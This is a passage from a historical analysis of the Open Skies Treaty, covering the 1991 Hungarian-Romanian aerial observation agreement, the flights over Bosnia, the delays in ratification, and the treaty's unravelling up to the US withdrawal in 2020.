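This was probably easier to accept for two armies that had spent decades in the same alliance and used much the same Soviet-designed equipment. Hungarian officers would have learned little from a close photograph of a Romanian tank, and mainly wanted to know where the tanks were.

### The demonstration flight of 29 June 1991

Seven weeks after the signing, and before the agreement was in force, the two governments held a demonstration and invited observers from every country in the multilateral talks. France had given both countries aerial cameras that recorded each scene on two rolls of film at once, so each side could take home an original negative. France also supplied machines to develop the film, and French technicians installed the equipment and trained the local staff.

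The Romanian An-30 landed at Tököl, a military airfield outside Budapest, on 28 June. Hungarian inspectors split into three groups to check the fuselage, electronics and camera, and finished in under three hours. They were quick because the Hungarian air force had used this type of aircraft for decades, so their time is a poor guide to how long a team would need with an unfamiliar plane. The crew then made a short flight to check the camera and submitted its route, which the Hungarians approved.

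The An-30 took off at eight the next morning, and the foreign observers followed in a Hungarian transport plane. Over Hungary, the An-30 photographed a civilian airport, an airfield that Soviet forces had abandoned, an exercise ground and a military college, which had put its heavy weapons on display for the occasion. After a brief landing in Romania, it went on to a military airfield, a training ground, an ammunition depot and a railway junction.

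The cloud base over Hungary was at 2,000 to 3,000 metres. The crew flew at 1,500 metres and took pictures with a resolution of 10 to 15 centimetres. In Romania it was raining, and the cloud came down to 400 metres in places. Both governments badly wanted the demonstration to succeed, so the crew took the risk of flying at 200 to 250 metres, where the camera recorded details of 2 to 3 centimetres.

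The crew could not have taken either set of pictures under the later treaty. To meet its 30-centimetre resolution limit, the same camera would have had to be at 3,000 to 4,500 metres, in or above the cloud even on the Hungarian side. A blurring filter would have lowered that height, but hardly to 250 metres. Flying under the cloud also revealed far more about the host, because an image with 2-centimetre detail shows a vehicle's individual parts as well as its type.

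Navigation on the demonstration flight was harder than either side had expected. The aircraft's instruments were obsolete, the crew lacked detailed maps of the sites, and the camera had no electronic pointing device. At some sites the crew needed two to four passes to get a good photograph. The agreement forbids loitering over a site, so on a real observation flight they would not have got good photographs of some sites.

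A joint team developed the film in Bucharest. Some pictures were poor because of the weather and a slight fault in the camera's focusing mechanism.

Krasznai (1992) titled his paper on the agreement *A bilateral accord that helped resume the Open Skies Conference*. *Külügyi Szemle* (2002), a Hungarian foreign policy journal, likewise called the agreement extremely useful in convincing hesitant governments. Both sources are Hungarian, and the 2004 book that Krasznai co-wrote with Dunay repeats the point. Yet the same book attributes the breakthrough in the multilateral talks mainly to the failed coup in Moscow, seven weeks after the demonstration flight. The flight probably mattered in a smaller way, since Hungarian delegates drew on it extensively to prepare for the next round and observers had seen that two countries with modest means could carry it out.

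### The record to 1998

Dunay and colleagues count more than 30 flights under the agreement by the end of 1998. The two countries could make eight a year between them, so they made perhaps half of the flights they were allowed or a little more, depending on when the agreement took effect. The list of trial flights for those years includes only five missions between the two, so most of the bilateral flights seem to have been in addition to the nearly 400 trial missions.

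About 80 to 85 per cent of the images were of good quality, and the freedom to fly under low cloud must have helped. Hungary spent about 5,000 euros per flight, mostly on fuel, plus daily allowances for two camera technicians. The air force used some of the training flights it had to make anyway for observation. France supplied surplus film for free because it was close to its expiry date.

This figure leaves out the crews' pay, the aircraft, and the French cameras and developing machines, so it can't be compared directly with the American programme's cost of a little over $1 million per mission, which was 200 times higher. Three hours in the American OC-135B would have cost $7,500, fairly close to the Hungarian figure. Hungary and Romania saved money by doing without certification, special targets, ocean crossings and a large converted jet.

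### Did the flights improve relations?

Dunay and colleagues say that the flights "no doubt" contributed to solving bilateral problems and to the dramatic improvement in relations that followed. In September 1996 the two governments signed a basic treaty on good relations. *Magyar Külpolitikai Évkönyv, 1996* (1996), a yearbook of Hungarian foreign policy, includes the statement Prime Minister Gyula Horn made after the signing. At the end of that year a party representing Romania's Hungarians joined the government in Bucharest.

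There are other good explanations, though. Both countries wanted to join NATO, which had announced in 1995 that it would consider unresolved disputes with neighbours when choosing new members. Hungary signed a similar basic treaty with Slovakia in March 1995, though those two countries had no Open Skies agreement of their own. The timing also makes the flights a less likely cause, since they had been going on for years before Hungary and Romania could agree on their treaty.

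A wish to impress NATO may explain some of the flights, since it gave Hungary and Romania a reason to settle their quarrel and to be seen flying together. Dunay and colleagues describe the agreement as a product of the region's strong wish to align with the West. They say the two countries made a joint flight over Bosnia in June 1997, a few weeks before the NATO summit in Madrid, to show that they could spread stability.

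Under the agreement, crews and technicians from two armies with reasons to distrust each other worked together several times a year, including in the years before the basic treaty. *Külügyi Szemle* credits the agreement with improving military relations "in times of political tensions", and neither government seems to have broken off the flights over the minority dispute. This cooperation was an achievement even if the politicians would have made peace without it.

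### The flights over Bosnia

The delegations in Vienna had argued over whether to mention regional arrangements in the treaty. France and Hungary wanted to, but others feared this would distract from East-West issues, or thought that a slow, unarmed aircraft would make an easy target in a crisis. They compromised on one sentence in the preamble about using the flights in crisis management.

Bosnia was the first test. The Dayton peace agreement of November 1995 divided the country into two entities, the Bosnian-Croat Federation and the Serb-run Republika Srpska. In January 1996 the former enemies agreed to exchange military information and accept inspections. One of Dunay's co-authors, who supervised this work for the OSCE, proposed adding observation flights.

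In October 1996 Hungary and the United States held demonstration flights over Hungary for officers from the three Bosnian armies, Croatia and Yugoslavia. An eyewitness writes in *Open Skies over Bosnia* that officers from the different sides slowly opened up over four days of shared bus rides, flights, discussions and meals. In March 1997 Hungary and Romania offered Bosnia one of the flights from their own bilateral allowance.

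The flight needed permission from four authorities. The NATO-led Stabilisation Force controlled the airspace. The Bosnian state had sovereignty over it, but its three-member presidency had not met, so the foreign ministry acted in its place. The two entities, the Federation and Republika Srpska, commanded the armies that could have shot the aircraft down. Diplomats had particular trouble persuading the foreign ministry to consult Republika Srpska first. Without that consultation, either entity might have obstructed the flight.

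The Hungarian An-26 landed in Sarajevo on 17 June 1997 with a mixed Hungarian and Romanian crew. It could take only 25 observers, so it flew the same route on two days so that everyone could fly. Each flight lasted about three hours, covered some 1,000 kilometres and passed over nine military sites, six in the Federation and three in Republika Srpska. The three armies shared the work of lodging the visitors and providing transport and equipment.

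The pictures were poor because the An-26 flew too high and the weather was changeable. Air traffic controllers kept the plane at 5,000 to 6,000 metres, about twice the best height for its camera, because one of the armies' anti-aircraft batteries had locked its radar onto a NATO plane a few days earlier. Technicians developed the film in Sarajevo within 24 hours, and Hungarian, Romanian and local experts studied it together.

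Germany followed on 27 August with its Tu-154M. The parties had proposed 122 military and civilian sites along a 2,300-kilometre route, and the crew photographed about 70 per cent of them despite cloud in the last hour. The organisers had hoped to include western Croatia, but the Croatian government did not allow pictures of its territory, although it let the aircraft use Split airport. In early November the United States and Russia flew together in a Russian An-30. Washington was equipping and training the Federation's army and Moscow had supported the Serbs throughout the war, so a joint crew made a political point regardless of the images. The weather was bad and the images were generally very poor.

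Germany and Russia made another joint flight in 1998, France made one in 1999, and the Czech Republic flew missions in 2000 and 2001. Dunay and colleagues judge that the programme succeeded in building confidence, and write that the flights had become almost routine by the end of 1997. After the first flight, representatives of all three armies spoke in favour of a regional arrangement. But the military agreement of 1996 was already working better than other parts of the Dayton accords, which Dunay and colleagues attribute to war fatigue and a rough balance of forces. The flights may have been easy to accept because the parties had already stopped preparing for war.

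The Bosnian armies could not continue on their own, because neither entity had a suitable aircraft or the money for one. In April 2000 they settled for helicopter inspections with video cameras that Denmark supplied. The inspected entity provided the helicopter, which could not cross into the other entity's territory. OSCE's *Experimental aerial observation flights in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2000) announced a trial for that October in which a Czech aircraft and the entities' own helicopters would fly at the same time. A year later the two armies took part in simultaneous flights, one in each entity, according to OSCE's *Aerial observation flights take place in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2001).

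Dunay and colleagues call the helicopter scheme a minimum solution, because video from a helicopter covers less ground and in less detail than film from an aeroplane. The scheme may still have suited Bosnia, since they note elsewhere that the sensors the treaty permits cannot pick out a mortar, a more immediate worry in the former Yugoslavia than a tank division.

### The Balkan arrangement that failed

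The Dayton agreement also provided for talks on regional stability, which ran from March 1999 to July 2001. The participants included the successor states of Yugoslavia, several of their neighbours, and outside powers such as the United States and Russia. Delegations tried several times to include observation flights. In the spring of 2001 the French chairman proposed that states could fly over one another with multinational crews, agreeing on the sensors, resolution and image sharing for each mission.

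The United States insisted on removing any mention of aerial observation. According to Dunay and colleagues, it apparently preferred that the new states join the multilateral treaty, and it was concerned that such flights would endanger its troops in Bosnia and Kosovo. The final document merely reaffirmed the importance of the treaty. Dunay and colleagues call this a missed opportunity, but they also fault the French plan for containing no binding commitments. A government that disliked a particular visitor could have blocked the mission by failing to agree on its details. Most states in the region also cared more about joining NATO and the European Union than about regional schemes.

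The American preference proved workable for Bosnia, which joined the treaty. The treaty's 500th flight, in August 2008, was a Benelux mission over Bosnia with Canadian, Norwegian and Czech observers, according to OSCE's *500th flight marks milestone in Open Skies treaty* (2008). Bosnia was due to host another observation flight in June 2026, according to FENA's *Bosnia and Herzegovina to host international Open Skies observation flight* (2026). Serbia and Kosovo stayed outside the treaty, though both sent students to an observation course in Hungary in 2018, according to honvedelem.hu's *Open Skies Course Starts in Hungary* (2018).

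### Two states compared with twenty-seven

Hungary and Romania, as two governments of similar size, could avoid much of what made the treaty slow. They gave each other equal quotas, whereas the larger conference had to divide up the many requests to fly over Russia. Their agreement needed only two ratifications, so no third parliament could delay it. Because they had similar aircraft and cameras and few technical secrets from each other, they could drop the resolution limit and everything needed to enforce it. The United States and Russia could hardly have done the same, because each would have worried about what the other's better cameras might reveal from 250 metres.

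The agreement let Hungary and Romania photograph each other's territory, but it gave neither a view of Soviet or Russian forces, which were far larger than either country's. Both needed the multilateral treaty for that, which is probably why Hungary had put off Romania's first proposal. They also depended on France for their cameras and film.

The agreement would have been weakest in a crisis. Neither state may pass the images to a third state, and their commission acts only when both agree and keeps its proceedings confidential. If Romanian film had shown Hungarian armour gathering near the border, Romania could have complained to the commission, but Hungary could have blocked any decision, and Romania could not have shown the pictures to its future allies. Under the multilateral treaty, any member could have ordered a copy of the images.

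## Why did ratification take until 2001, and did the trial flights help?

Canada deposited the first ratification on 21 July 1992, and most other signatories followed without much argument at home. The treaty needed 20 ratifications, including those of eleven specific states. Eight of the eleven had deposited theirs by the end of November 1994, and the total rose from 19 to 22 on 28 June 1995, when Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg deposited together. Of the eleven, only Ukraine, Russia and Belarus had still not ratified, and the last of them did not deposit until more than six years later.

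The trial flights can't have had much to do with the early ratifications. By the end of 1994, eighteen states had ratified, and the signatories had flown only 27 trial missions. Iceland ratified without ever taking part in one. If the flights persuaded any parliament whose approval the treaty needed, it must have been Ukraine's, Russia's or Belarus's.

### Ukraine's failed votes

Dunay and colleagues report that Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, failed to approve the treaty in 1996 and again in 1998. They blame poor planning of the votes and some "particular concerns". A Ukrainian account they cite gives the dates and the votes cast but not the reasons. Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Ratifies Open Skies Treaty* (2000) and the Congressional Research Service both count three failed attempts.

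A few Ukrainian officials feared espionage, but money seems to have worried them more. Ukraine would have to prepare its airfields for foreign crews and might be unable to afford all the flights it was entitled to make. Dunay and colleagues accept the worry about airfields but dismiss the one about flights, because a state need not use its active quota. That is correct, but a country that had to host nine flights a year at first and could pay for only two or three of its own would have got a worse deal than its neighbours, and a deputy could reasonably object to that.

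American crews made a trial flight over Ukraine in June 1998, partly to show Ukrainian officials that the procedures would not be too costly or intrusive, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is the clearest case of a trial flight meant to persuade. The Rada did not approve the treaty until 2 March 2000, some twenty months later, and by then its leadership had changed.

Jamestown Foundation's *Verkhovna Rada Approves Key Military Agreements* attributes the delay to the left-wing leaders of Ukraine's parliament. After President Leonid Kuchma won re-election in late 1999, a centre-right majority formed, and at his request it passed the treaty by 250 votes to 5 while the left declined to vote. On the same day it approved an agreement on the legal status of NATO troops exercising in Ukraine. A NATO delegation was visiting, and NATO (2000) welcomed the vote on the troops within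 hours. Parliament seems to have passed Open Skies as part of a gesture towards the alliance. The 250 votes were only 24 more than a majority of the 450 seats, so the treaty would probably have failed again under the old leadership, however well the American flights had gone.

### Six and a half years in the Duma

President Boris Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, on 13 September 1994. The Duma approved it on 18 April 2001.

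The Russian military opposed ratification because officers remembered the American U-2 flights and feared more espionage. Dunay and colleagues think the deadlock between Yeltsin and the Duma mattered much more. They add that the United States did little to press Russia to ratify because it cared more about START, the agreements to cut long-range nuclear weapons. By 1995 the American priority was START II, which Russia had also not ratified. Russian officials could see this, and Open Skies became less urgent to them as well.

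Cost was another obstacle, partly because of Moscow's own choices. An American estimate put the price of hosting one flight at $25,000 to $35,000, so the 31 flights a year that Russia and Belarus initially had to accept would have cost roughly $1 million by American standards. The taxi option was a larger expense, because a host that insists on using its own aircraft must eventually fit it with every permitted sensor. Arms Control Association's *Russian Duma Approves Open Skies Treaty* lists Russia's insistence on using its own aircraft among the reasons for the delay.

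The deadlock explains much of the wait, but not all of it. The Duma could pass an arms control treaty when the government pressed hard enough. In the autumn of 1997, with Yeltsin still in office, it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which committed Russia to an expensive programme of destroying its chemical weapons. It approved START II in April 2000, less than four months after Yeltsin resigned, which fits the view that he had been the obstacle. But Open Skies took another year, most likely because it was a low priority.

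The Duma approved the treaty in April 2001 by 281 votes to 103, in a private session. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Duma Ratifies Open Skies Treaty* (2001), the Communist and Agrarian blocs opposed it because NATO was expanding and relations with Washington were getting worse. President Vladimir Putin had cited the same expansion as a reason to ratify. His government argued in an opinion sent to the Duma on 13 March that the flights would help Russia check whether NATO kept its promise not to station substantial combat forces permanently in its new member states.

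The government also told the deputies that the first stage would need no extra spending and that the second would cost about 1.8 billion roubles by 2006. At the exchange rate of the time, that was a little over $60 million, close to the $62 million the US Air Force was spending to equip its Open Skies aircraft. The treaty's transition period for taxi aircraft ended at the end of 2005, so much of the money was probably needed to keep the taxi option.

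### What Russia expected to gain

Dunay and colleagues quote an analytical note on the treaty that the Duma's governing council received in February 2001. Its main estimate is that Open Skies images, taken on Russia's own flights or copied from other states, would add information equal to 6 to 7 per cent of Russia's total.

As quoted, the note describes these images as covering "the 0.3-0.6 micrometer spectrum", which Russia "essentially does not possess". This can't be right, because that is the wavelength of ordinary visible light, which any camera records. In a footnote, Dunay and colleagues read the figures as a resolution of 30 to 60 centimetres, which makes sense because Russian satellites were weaker than American ones at that level of detail. The estimate is harder to check, because the quoted passages do not explain what "information volume" measures or whether the figure was based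 on film from the trials.

The Duma's Defence Committee went further and told deputies, citing defence ministry sources, that the ratio of intelligence gained to intelligence lost would be "25 to 1". It did not explain the ratio either. The figure may simply be the number of countries involved, since Russia would be able to observe 25 other member states in return for opening its own territory.

The 6 to 7 per cent figure is the more believable of the two, and it is modest. According to the note, the treaty would also be cheap. Russia could lease its observation planes to countries that had none and sell them equipment and ground services. The note concluded that the treaty would make up for some of the West's superiority in gathering information "with minimal expenditures". Russian officials in 2001 thus recommended the flights for the intelligence Russia would gain, although the Soviet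 delegation had feared in 1990 that they would give Western states an intelligence advantage.

### Why Russia and Belarus waited until 2 November

Belarus had always said that it would act on the treaty once Russia did. Its lower house approved the treaty by 86 votes to 2 on 3 May 2001, and its upper house followed on 17 May, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia, Belarus Move Toward Open Skies Treaty Ratification* (2001). Russia's upper house had voted on 16 May, and Putin signed the law on 28 May. Neither government deposited its ratification for another five months.

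The timing was probably due to a rule about the first round of flights. The first distribution of quotas lasted from entry into force until the end of the following year. If the treaty had taken effect in autumn 2001, the members would have had only until the end of 2002 to certify their aircraft and make the flights. Starting at the beginning of 2002 would give them until the end of 2003.

Russia and Belarus deposited their ratifications on 2 November 2001, as OSCE's *All conditions fulfilled for Open Skies Treaty to enter into force* (2001) announced three days later. The treaty entered into force 60 days after the deposit, on 1 January 2002. If they had deposited a day earlier, it would have taken effect on 31 December and the members would have lost a year, so the timing was probably deliberate. By then Russia was also helping with the preparations, as its delegation and Ukraine's had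 jointly proposed that the OSCC restart its working groups.

### Did the flights bring ratification closer?

The best evidence that the trial flights helped is the change in the Russian military's position. The military was a centre of opposition to the treaty in the mid-1990s, but by 2001 the defence ministry was supplying the Duma with arguments in favour. In between, Russian crews had flown over the United States, Germany and other NATO countries, and Russian officers had hosted visiting crews, checked their cameras and watched them develop their film. An officer who has seen what a foreign crew can photograph at a resolution of 30 centimetres has less to fear from the flights and knows what he can learn from his own.

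But the flights may have followed from this change instead of causing it. Dunay and colleagues write that Russia's attitude became far more cooperative and that this "was reflected in" its more frequent trial flights. Russia's delegation in Vienna also became more accommodating after 1996, at about the time its crews began to fly more often. Someone in Moscow may have decided to be more helpful, which would explain both the flights and the new tone in the commission.

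The flights also went on for years without persuading the Duma to ratify the treaty. Russia took part in 11 to 13 missions every year from 1997 to 2000, but the treaty passed only after the president and the parliament changed at the turn of 2000. The Ukrainian case looks much the same. Trials could reassure generals about cameras, but they did not affect the quarrels between president and parliament, which Dunay and colleagues consider the bigger obstacle.

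The flights may even have delayed ratification. Russia benefited from them without being bound by the treaty. It accepted only about a quarter of the flights the treaty would have required and did not have to fit the full set of sensors. A government in that position has little reason to use its influence on a difficult vote.

This explanation is inferred from incentives and has two weaknesses. Russia hardly flew between 1994 and 1996 and still did not ratify, so the benefits of trial flights cannot explain the delay in those years. The trials also lacked two things that Russian officials wanted in 2001. Trial partners kept their images to themselves, while the treaty would let Russia order copies from every other member's flights. The note to the Duma counted this as a benefit. A trial flight over Poland also required Poland's consent, so Russia needed a right to fly if it wanted to watch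 NATO's new members when relations were bad.

Russian documents could settle much of this. The defence ministry's advice to the Duma from 1994 onwards would show when the ministry dropped its objections and whether it cited the trial missions. The Duma's calendar would show whether Yeltsin's government asked for a vote in 1997 or 1998. If it did and the deputies refused, the deadlock caused the delay. If it never asked, the treaty was not urgent enough, and the comfortable trial arrangement becomes a more likely cause. It would also help to know whether the 6 to 7 per cent came from measuring trial film or from a desk calculation.

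Without those documents, the best guide is a comparison with START II, which had no such trials and which Russia also ratified only after Yeltsin left office. The flights probably weakened the military's objections, which made the 2001 vote easier to win, but they had little influence on its date.

### From certification to the first quota flights

The trials did much more for what came next. Seven months after the treaty took effect, the members had certified the aircraft of 16 states and were ready to fly. They followed a schedule that the OSCC had adopted on 17 December 2001:

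| Dates in 2002 | Place | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 15–29 April | Nordholz, Germany | Hungary, Ukraine, and Russia with Belarus |
| 8–15 May | Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, Ohio | United States |
| 19–26 June | Orléans, France | The sensor pod shared by ten countries |
| 8–16 July | Brize Norton, England | Britain and Bulgaria |

The commission's chair issued six practical arrangements with the schedule, and Dunay and colleagues write that the experts drew on the experience of the trial years. The German trial at Köln-Wahn in 1997 had attracted more observers than the rules allowed, so the members now agreed on a method for sharing out the places. The 2001 exercise at Fürstenfeldbruck was the model for joint certifications like the one at Nordholz. A certificate for one C-130 with the shared pod would cover the planes of all ten countries, provided they did extra tests beforehand. The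 members also settled how to determine a camera's minimum height during a certification and agreed to exchange the technical data on CD-ROM.

All five systems that rehearsed at Fürstenfeldbruck in 2001 passed certification in 2002. This suggests that rehearsing helped but does not prove it, because the states that rehearsed were also the ones closest to being ready. The Czech Republic and Romania had brought aircraft to the earlier gathering there, in 2000, but did not certify them in 2002. In 2004, Dunay and colleagues wrote that this might happen that year.

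For the treaty's first seven months, until the end of July 2002, members could fly over one another only by bilateral agreement, so no member yet had to accept a flight. The quota flights began on 1 August, and the first round ran until 31 December 2003.

Russia was then more relaxed about foreign aircraft than it had been in the last years of the trials, when visitors always flew in types that Russia used. On 22 July 2002 it announced that it would normally not supply a plane for flights starting from Ulan-Ude in Siberia, because its only certified aircraft were medium-range An-30s and because of money and logistics. In 2002 and 2003 it also let France, Britain and the United States each make a flight from the Moscow area without using its right to provide the aircraft. Having the right to insist on its own aircraft may have made Russia more willing to accept foreign ones.

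### What the delay cost

The signatories needed some of the ten years to prepare. The United States did not have two aircraft fully ready until 1996, and the first comprehensive trial certification took place in June 1997. If the remaining states had ratified in 1995, the first quota flights would have started with half-tested procedures. The delay did most of its harm from 1998 on, when the trials brought smaller gains. Crews kept in practice, and the 2001 exercise showed that the German and French test targets gave different results, but the commission's working groups were not meeting.

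Aircraft grew old during the wait. Britain, which had flown an Andover over Russia in 1992, certified one in July 2002 and retired it the following April. Germany, the busiest participant in the trials, lost its observation plane in 1997 and announced in July 1998 that it would no longer fly its own aircraft, so it had none when the treaty entered into force.

The sensors were also incomplete. Governments had little reason to pay for instruments that no binding rule yet required. In May 2004 no member had a radar in service, the United States and Russia were still developing their infrared scanners, Germany's was in storage, and Russia's panoramic and video cameras were only planned. On the early quota flights, members relied mainly on ordinary cameras, as the trial crews had.

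Those cameras used film, and the rules for them dated from 1992. By 2000 manufacturers offered digital aerial cameras that could record in stereo and colour, with a resolution of between 10 centimetres and a metre. The commission could not approve better sensors, because that power was not among the provisions that the signatories applied before the treaty entered into force. The delay only partly explains the outdated rules, since members took eight years after 2002 to agree on rules for digital cameras.

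Years of voluntary flying also let countries develop their own habits. When the commission's working group on rules and procedures met again, delegations proposed solutions based on their own practices, and Dunay and colleagues report that agreement was slow. The members postponed some questions until they had more experience. They had also become less familiar with their own rules, and in October 2001 they held a two-day seminar in Vienna, partly to review the treaty's main provisions and recall the commission's earlier decisions.

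The delay also held up Finland and Sweden, which had taken part in the trials but could not become members until the treaty was in force. The commission approved their applications on 4 February 2002, five weeks after the treaty took effect.

By then Europe had changed too. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO, companies were selling satellite pictures of military bases, and most member states had no wish to fly over most of the others. A little earlier, Pál Dunay, who co-wrote the 2004 history, suggested in *The Treaty on Open Skies in Force* that the treaty "might have lost its relevance as an instrument of European security policy", though he still saw some use for it in verification and confidence-building. His doubt applies less to the countries near Russia, where governments still wanted the pictures. But if the treaty had entered into force in 1997, it would have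 had several years to prove useful before satellite images went on sale.

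## Why did the treaty come apart after 2002?

Russia made the first quota flight in August 2002 and the United States made its first flight that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. By October 2019 the members had made about 1,500 flights, nearly four times the number of trial missions. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia in December 2021. Most of the disputes were over where a crew could fly, and few were over the aircraft, inspections and film processing that had occupied the trial crews. Both governments eventually decided that the flights were no longer worth the trouble.

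### Seventeen years of flights

At first, members had to accept only part of their overflight quotas. The full quotas applied from 1 January 2006, according to the OSCE. By 2009, members were making about 100 flights a year, compared with 73 missions in the busiest years of the trials.

Most of these flights were between Russia and NATO. At American urging, NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another, and Spitzer notes that Hungary and Romania had to end their 1991 bilateral agreement after joining the alliance. France had argued in 1990 for a treaty among individual states, but in practice two sides watched each other. In 2017 Russia made all 42 flights it was entitled to, seven of them over the United States, while American crews made 16 over Russia and Belarus. By the State Department's count, by 2019 the United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia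 had flown over the United States.

Eight more states joined between 2002 and 2005, bringing the membership to 34. All eight had taken part in trial missions as non-members. Turkey blocked Cyprus's application in 2002. Greece later wanted every agenda of the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) to mention the application, and Turkey objected. Without an agreed agenda, the commission could take no decisions from January 2011 to July 2012. The members must have found a way around this, because they made 100 flights in 2012 even though the commission normally has to approve each year's quotas.

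The treaty also survived the start of the war in Ukraine. Russia cancelled an American flight in April 2014, according to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. But between April and July Western crews flew some twenty missions on the Russian side of the Ukrainian border. In May Russia offered to let flights over its territory include Crimea, which it had just annexed. The other members refused, because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian.

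### The 500-kilometre limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a Russian region on the Baltic, between Poland and Lithuania, with no land link to the rest of Russia. Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres. Russian officials complained that in 2014 a Polish crew had flown back and forth over the small region and held up civil air traffic. The United States replied that the treaty sets a maximum distance for each airfield and does not let the host set a lower limit for a particular region.

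The American reading of the treaty is better. A host worried about air traffic can propose another time or altitude, but the treaty doesn't allow it to limit flight distance over one part of its territory.

The 500-kilometre limit made Kaliningrad harder to search. The region covers about 15,000 square kilometres and measures some 200 kilometres from east to west, so a 500-kilometre route could cross it two and a half times. The American panoramic camera of 2002 photographed a strip 23 kilometres wide, so it could cover at most 11,500 square kilometres over that distance. A camera with a 12-kilometre strip would cover 6,000. Observers who knew which bases they wanted could still photograph many of them, but those looking for something that had moved might need a second flight, which would use up more of their quota.

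### Georgia and the year without flights

Abkhazia and South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised both as independent states, but very few other governments did. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of a border with a non-member. This rule closes a strip of Russia along the Abkhaz border if Abkhazia is a state, but not if it is part of Georgia, which is a member.

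In May 2010 Russia rejected a route proposed by an American and Romanian crew because the route entered this strip, and in October 2011 Russia told the commission that it would keep refusing such routes. The strip was a tiny part of Russia, but a Western government that accepted the refusal would have conceded that Abkhazia was a separate country.

Russia and Georgia cooperated under the treaty until 2012, even after their war in 2008. Russia flew over Georgia once a year from 2004 to 2011, sharing the flight with Britain. Georgia flew over Russia with Norway in 2007 and with the United States at the end of July 2008, days before the fighting began. In April 2012, Georgia's ambassador told the commission that his country would accept no more flights with Russian participation and would make none over Russia.

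The treaty doesn't let a state refuse all flights by one neighbour, so Georgia had answered Russia's breach with a wider one. Russia had closed a strip of its territory, while Georgia closed its whole territory to Russian observers. Western governments supported Georgia's position that Abkhazia and South Ossetia belonged to it.

This dispute stopped all quota flights from 1 January 2018. The members agree on each year's active quotas as a single package, by consensus. When Russia asked for a flight over Georgia, Georgia refused the whole package. Crews stayed in practice on training flights that states arranged among themselves, much as they had before 2002. In December 2018 an American crew flew over Ukraine at Ukraine's invitation, eleven days after Russian forces had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near Crimea.

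The dispute over a single flight prevented about a hundred others. It ended when Russia dropped its request in October 2018. The commission then approved the quotas for 2019, and an American crew flew over Russia again on 21 February.

### The exercise of September 2019

In September 2019, seven months after the flights resumed, Russia again refused a route, barring a joint American and Canadian crew from flying one segment near a large military exercise called Tsentr. Russia cited flight safety, and American officials objected that the flights were supposed to observe exactly such exercises.

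Safety is a legitimate ground for objecting to a flight under the treaty, and a live-fire exercise is dangerous for an unarmed propeller plane or an old jet. But a safety objection can only delay or reroute a flight, and it can't justify leaving a site unseen until the exercise is over.

### Restrictions in reply

In September 2017 the United States told the commission that from January 2018 it would restrict Russian flights in the western part of the country until Russia complied. It also shortened the flights allowed over Hawaii and withdrew access to two air force bases, in Georgia and South Dakota, where Russian crews had stayed overnight. The United States maintained that the treaty allowed these measures. Russia responded by barring American crews from three of its own bases. According to The Moscow Times (2020), the treaty gave each country four air bases for the flights, so losing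 a few stopping places made it harder to cover the territory.

Other members closed airspace too. In February 2016 Turkey refused to let a Russian crew fly along the Syrian border and over airfields that housed NATO aircraft. Turkish fighters had shot down a Russian bomber near the border ten weeks earlier. Russia could fairly point out that a NATO member had restricted flights, as NATO accused Russia of doing.

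### The quarrel over digital cameras

The trial crews had relied on film. Russia was the first member to replace film with digital cameras, certifying a system in 2014 and beginning digital flights that July. In February 2016 it asked to use digital cameras over the United States. The chairmen of the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and armed services urged President Barack Obama to refuse, and accused Russia of using the treaty to expand its espionage. The Congressional Research Service (2016) reported that some Pentagon officials also had doubts. Obama's administration approved the request on 28 June.

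Critics worried that better cameras would help Russia make up for its weaker satellites, and Russian officials had told the Duma much the same in 2001. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2019 that other analysts had replied that the cameras were commercial models that stayed within the treaty's resolution limit and showed less detail than commercial satellites. The critics had a technical point, since software can sharpen some blurred pictures. But the treaty's members could not have adopted their 2010 rules for digital cameras if the United States had objected.

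The dispute resumed in September 2018, when two new Russian Tu-214 jets came up for certification at Kubinka, near Moscow. Every head of delegation except the American signed the final document. The United States gave no public explanation, and announced on 19 September, eight days after the event ended, that it would sign.

The Congressional Research Service attributes the lack of flights in 2018 to this dispute over cameras. Spitzer's explanation is more convincing, because a dispute about Georgia had already stopped the flights in January, eight months before the jets came up for certification.

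The American planes were in worse shape than Russia's. Boeing had built the two OC-135s in the 1960s, and technical failures had cut several missions short. In January 2014 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended delaying their modernisation because satellite images were easy to obtain. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, instead wanted aircraft as good as Russia's, and the administration asked Congress for $222 million to buy two.

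The House Armed Services Committee rejected the funding in May 2018, but the defence act that Trump signed in August included it, on condition that the administration first certify that it had imposed countermeasures on Russia. Several news outlets reported that Trump had blocked the funding, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology describes it as suspended until Russia complied completely. Spitzer shows that this misreads the act, which required complete compliance only before American delegates could vote on infrared and radar sensors. In the summer of 2018, the United States therefore still planned to fly for many more years.

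### The American withdrawal

Trump announced the US withdrawal on 21 May 2020. "Until they adhere we will pull out," he said of the Russians, as quoted in Shephard Media's *US pulls out of Treaty on Open Skies*. The United States gave the required six months' notice on 22 May and left on 22 November.

The Trump administration said it was leaving the treaty because Russia was violating it and because the United States could get the same images faster and more cheaply from its own or commercial satellites, according to TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said the treaty was as "irrelevant as the VHS recorder or cassette deck". These reasons don't fit together well. Trump's words implied that Russia could keep the United States in the treaty by ending its violations, but satellites would have been just as good, and the treaty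 just as outdated, if Russia had reopened all its territory.

Russia denied that it had broken the treaty, and a deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said that nothing prevented further talks. America's allies agreed with its complaint but stayed in the treaty. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that Russia had restricted flights for years in ways inconsistent with the treaty and that the allies were trying to bring it back to full compliance, according to The Express Tribune's *NATO allies remain committed to arms control treaty* (2020). Sixteen former senior European military and defence officials asked the United States to reconsider, and urged European governments to stay in even if the Americans left and not to shorten or ban flights themselves.

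American officials knew what the allies stood to lose, and said the United States was working on a way to replace the images they got from American flights.

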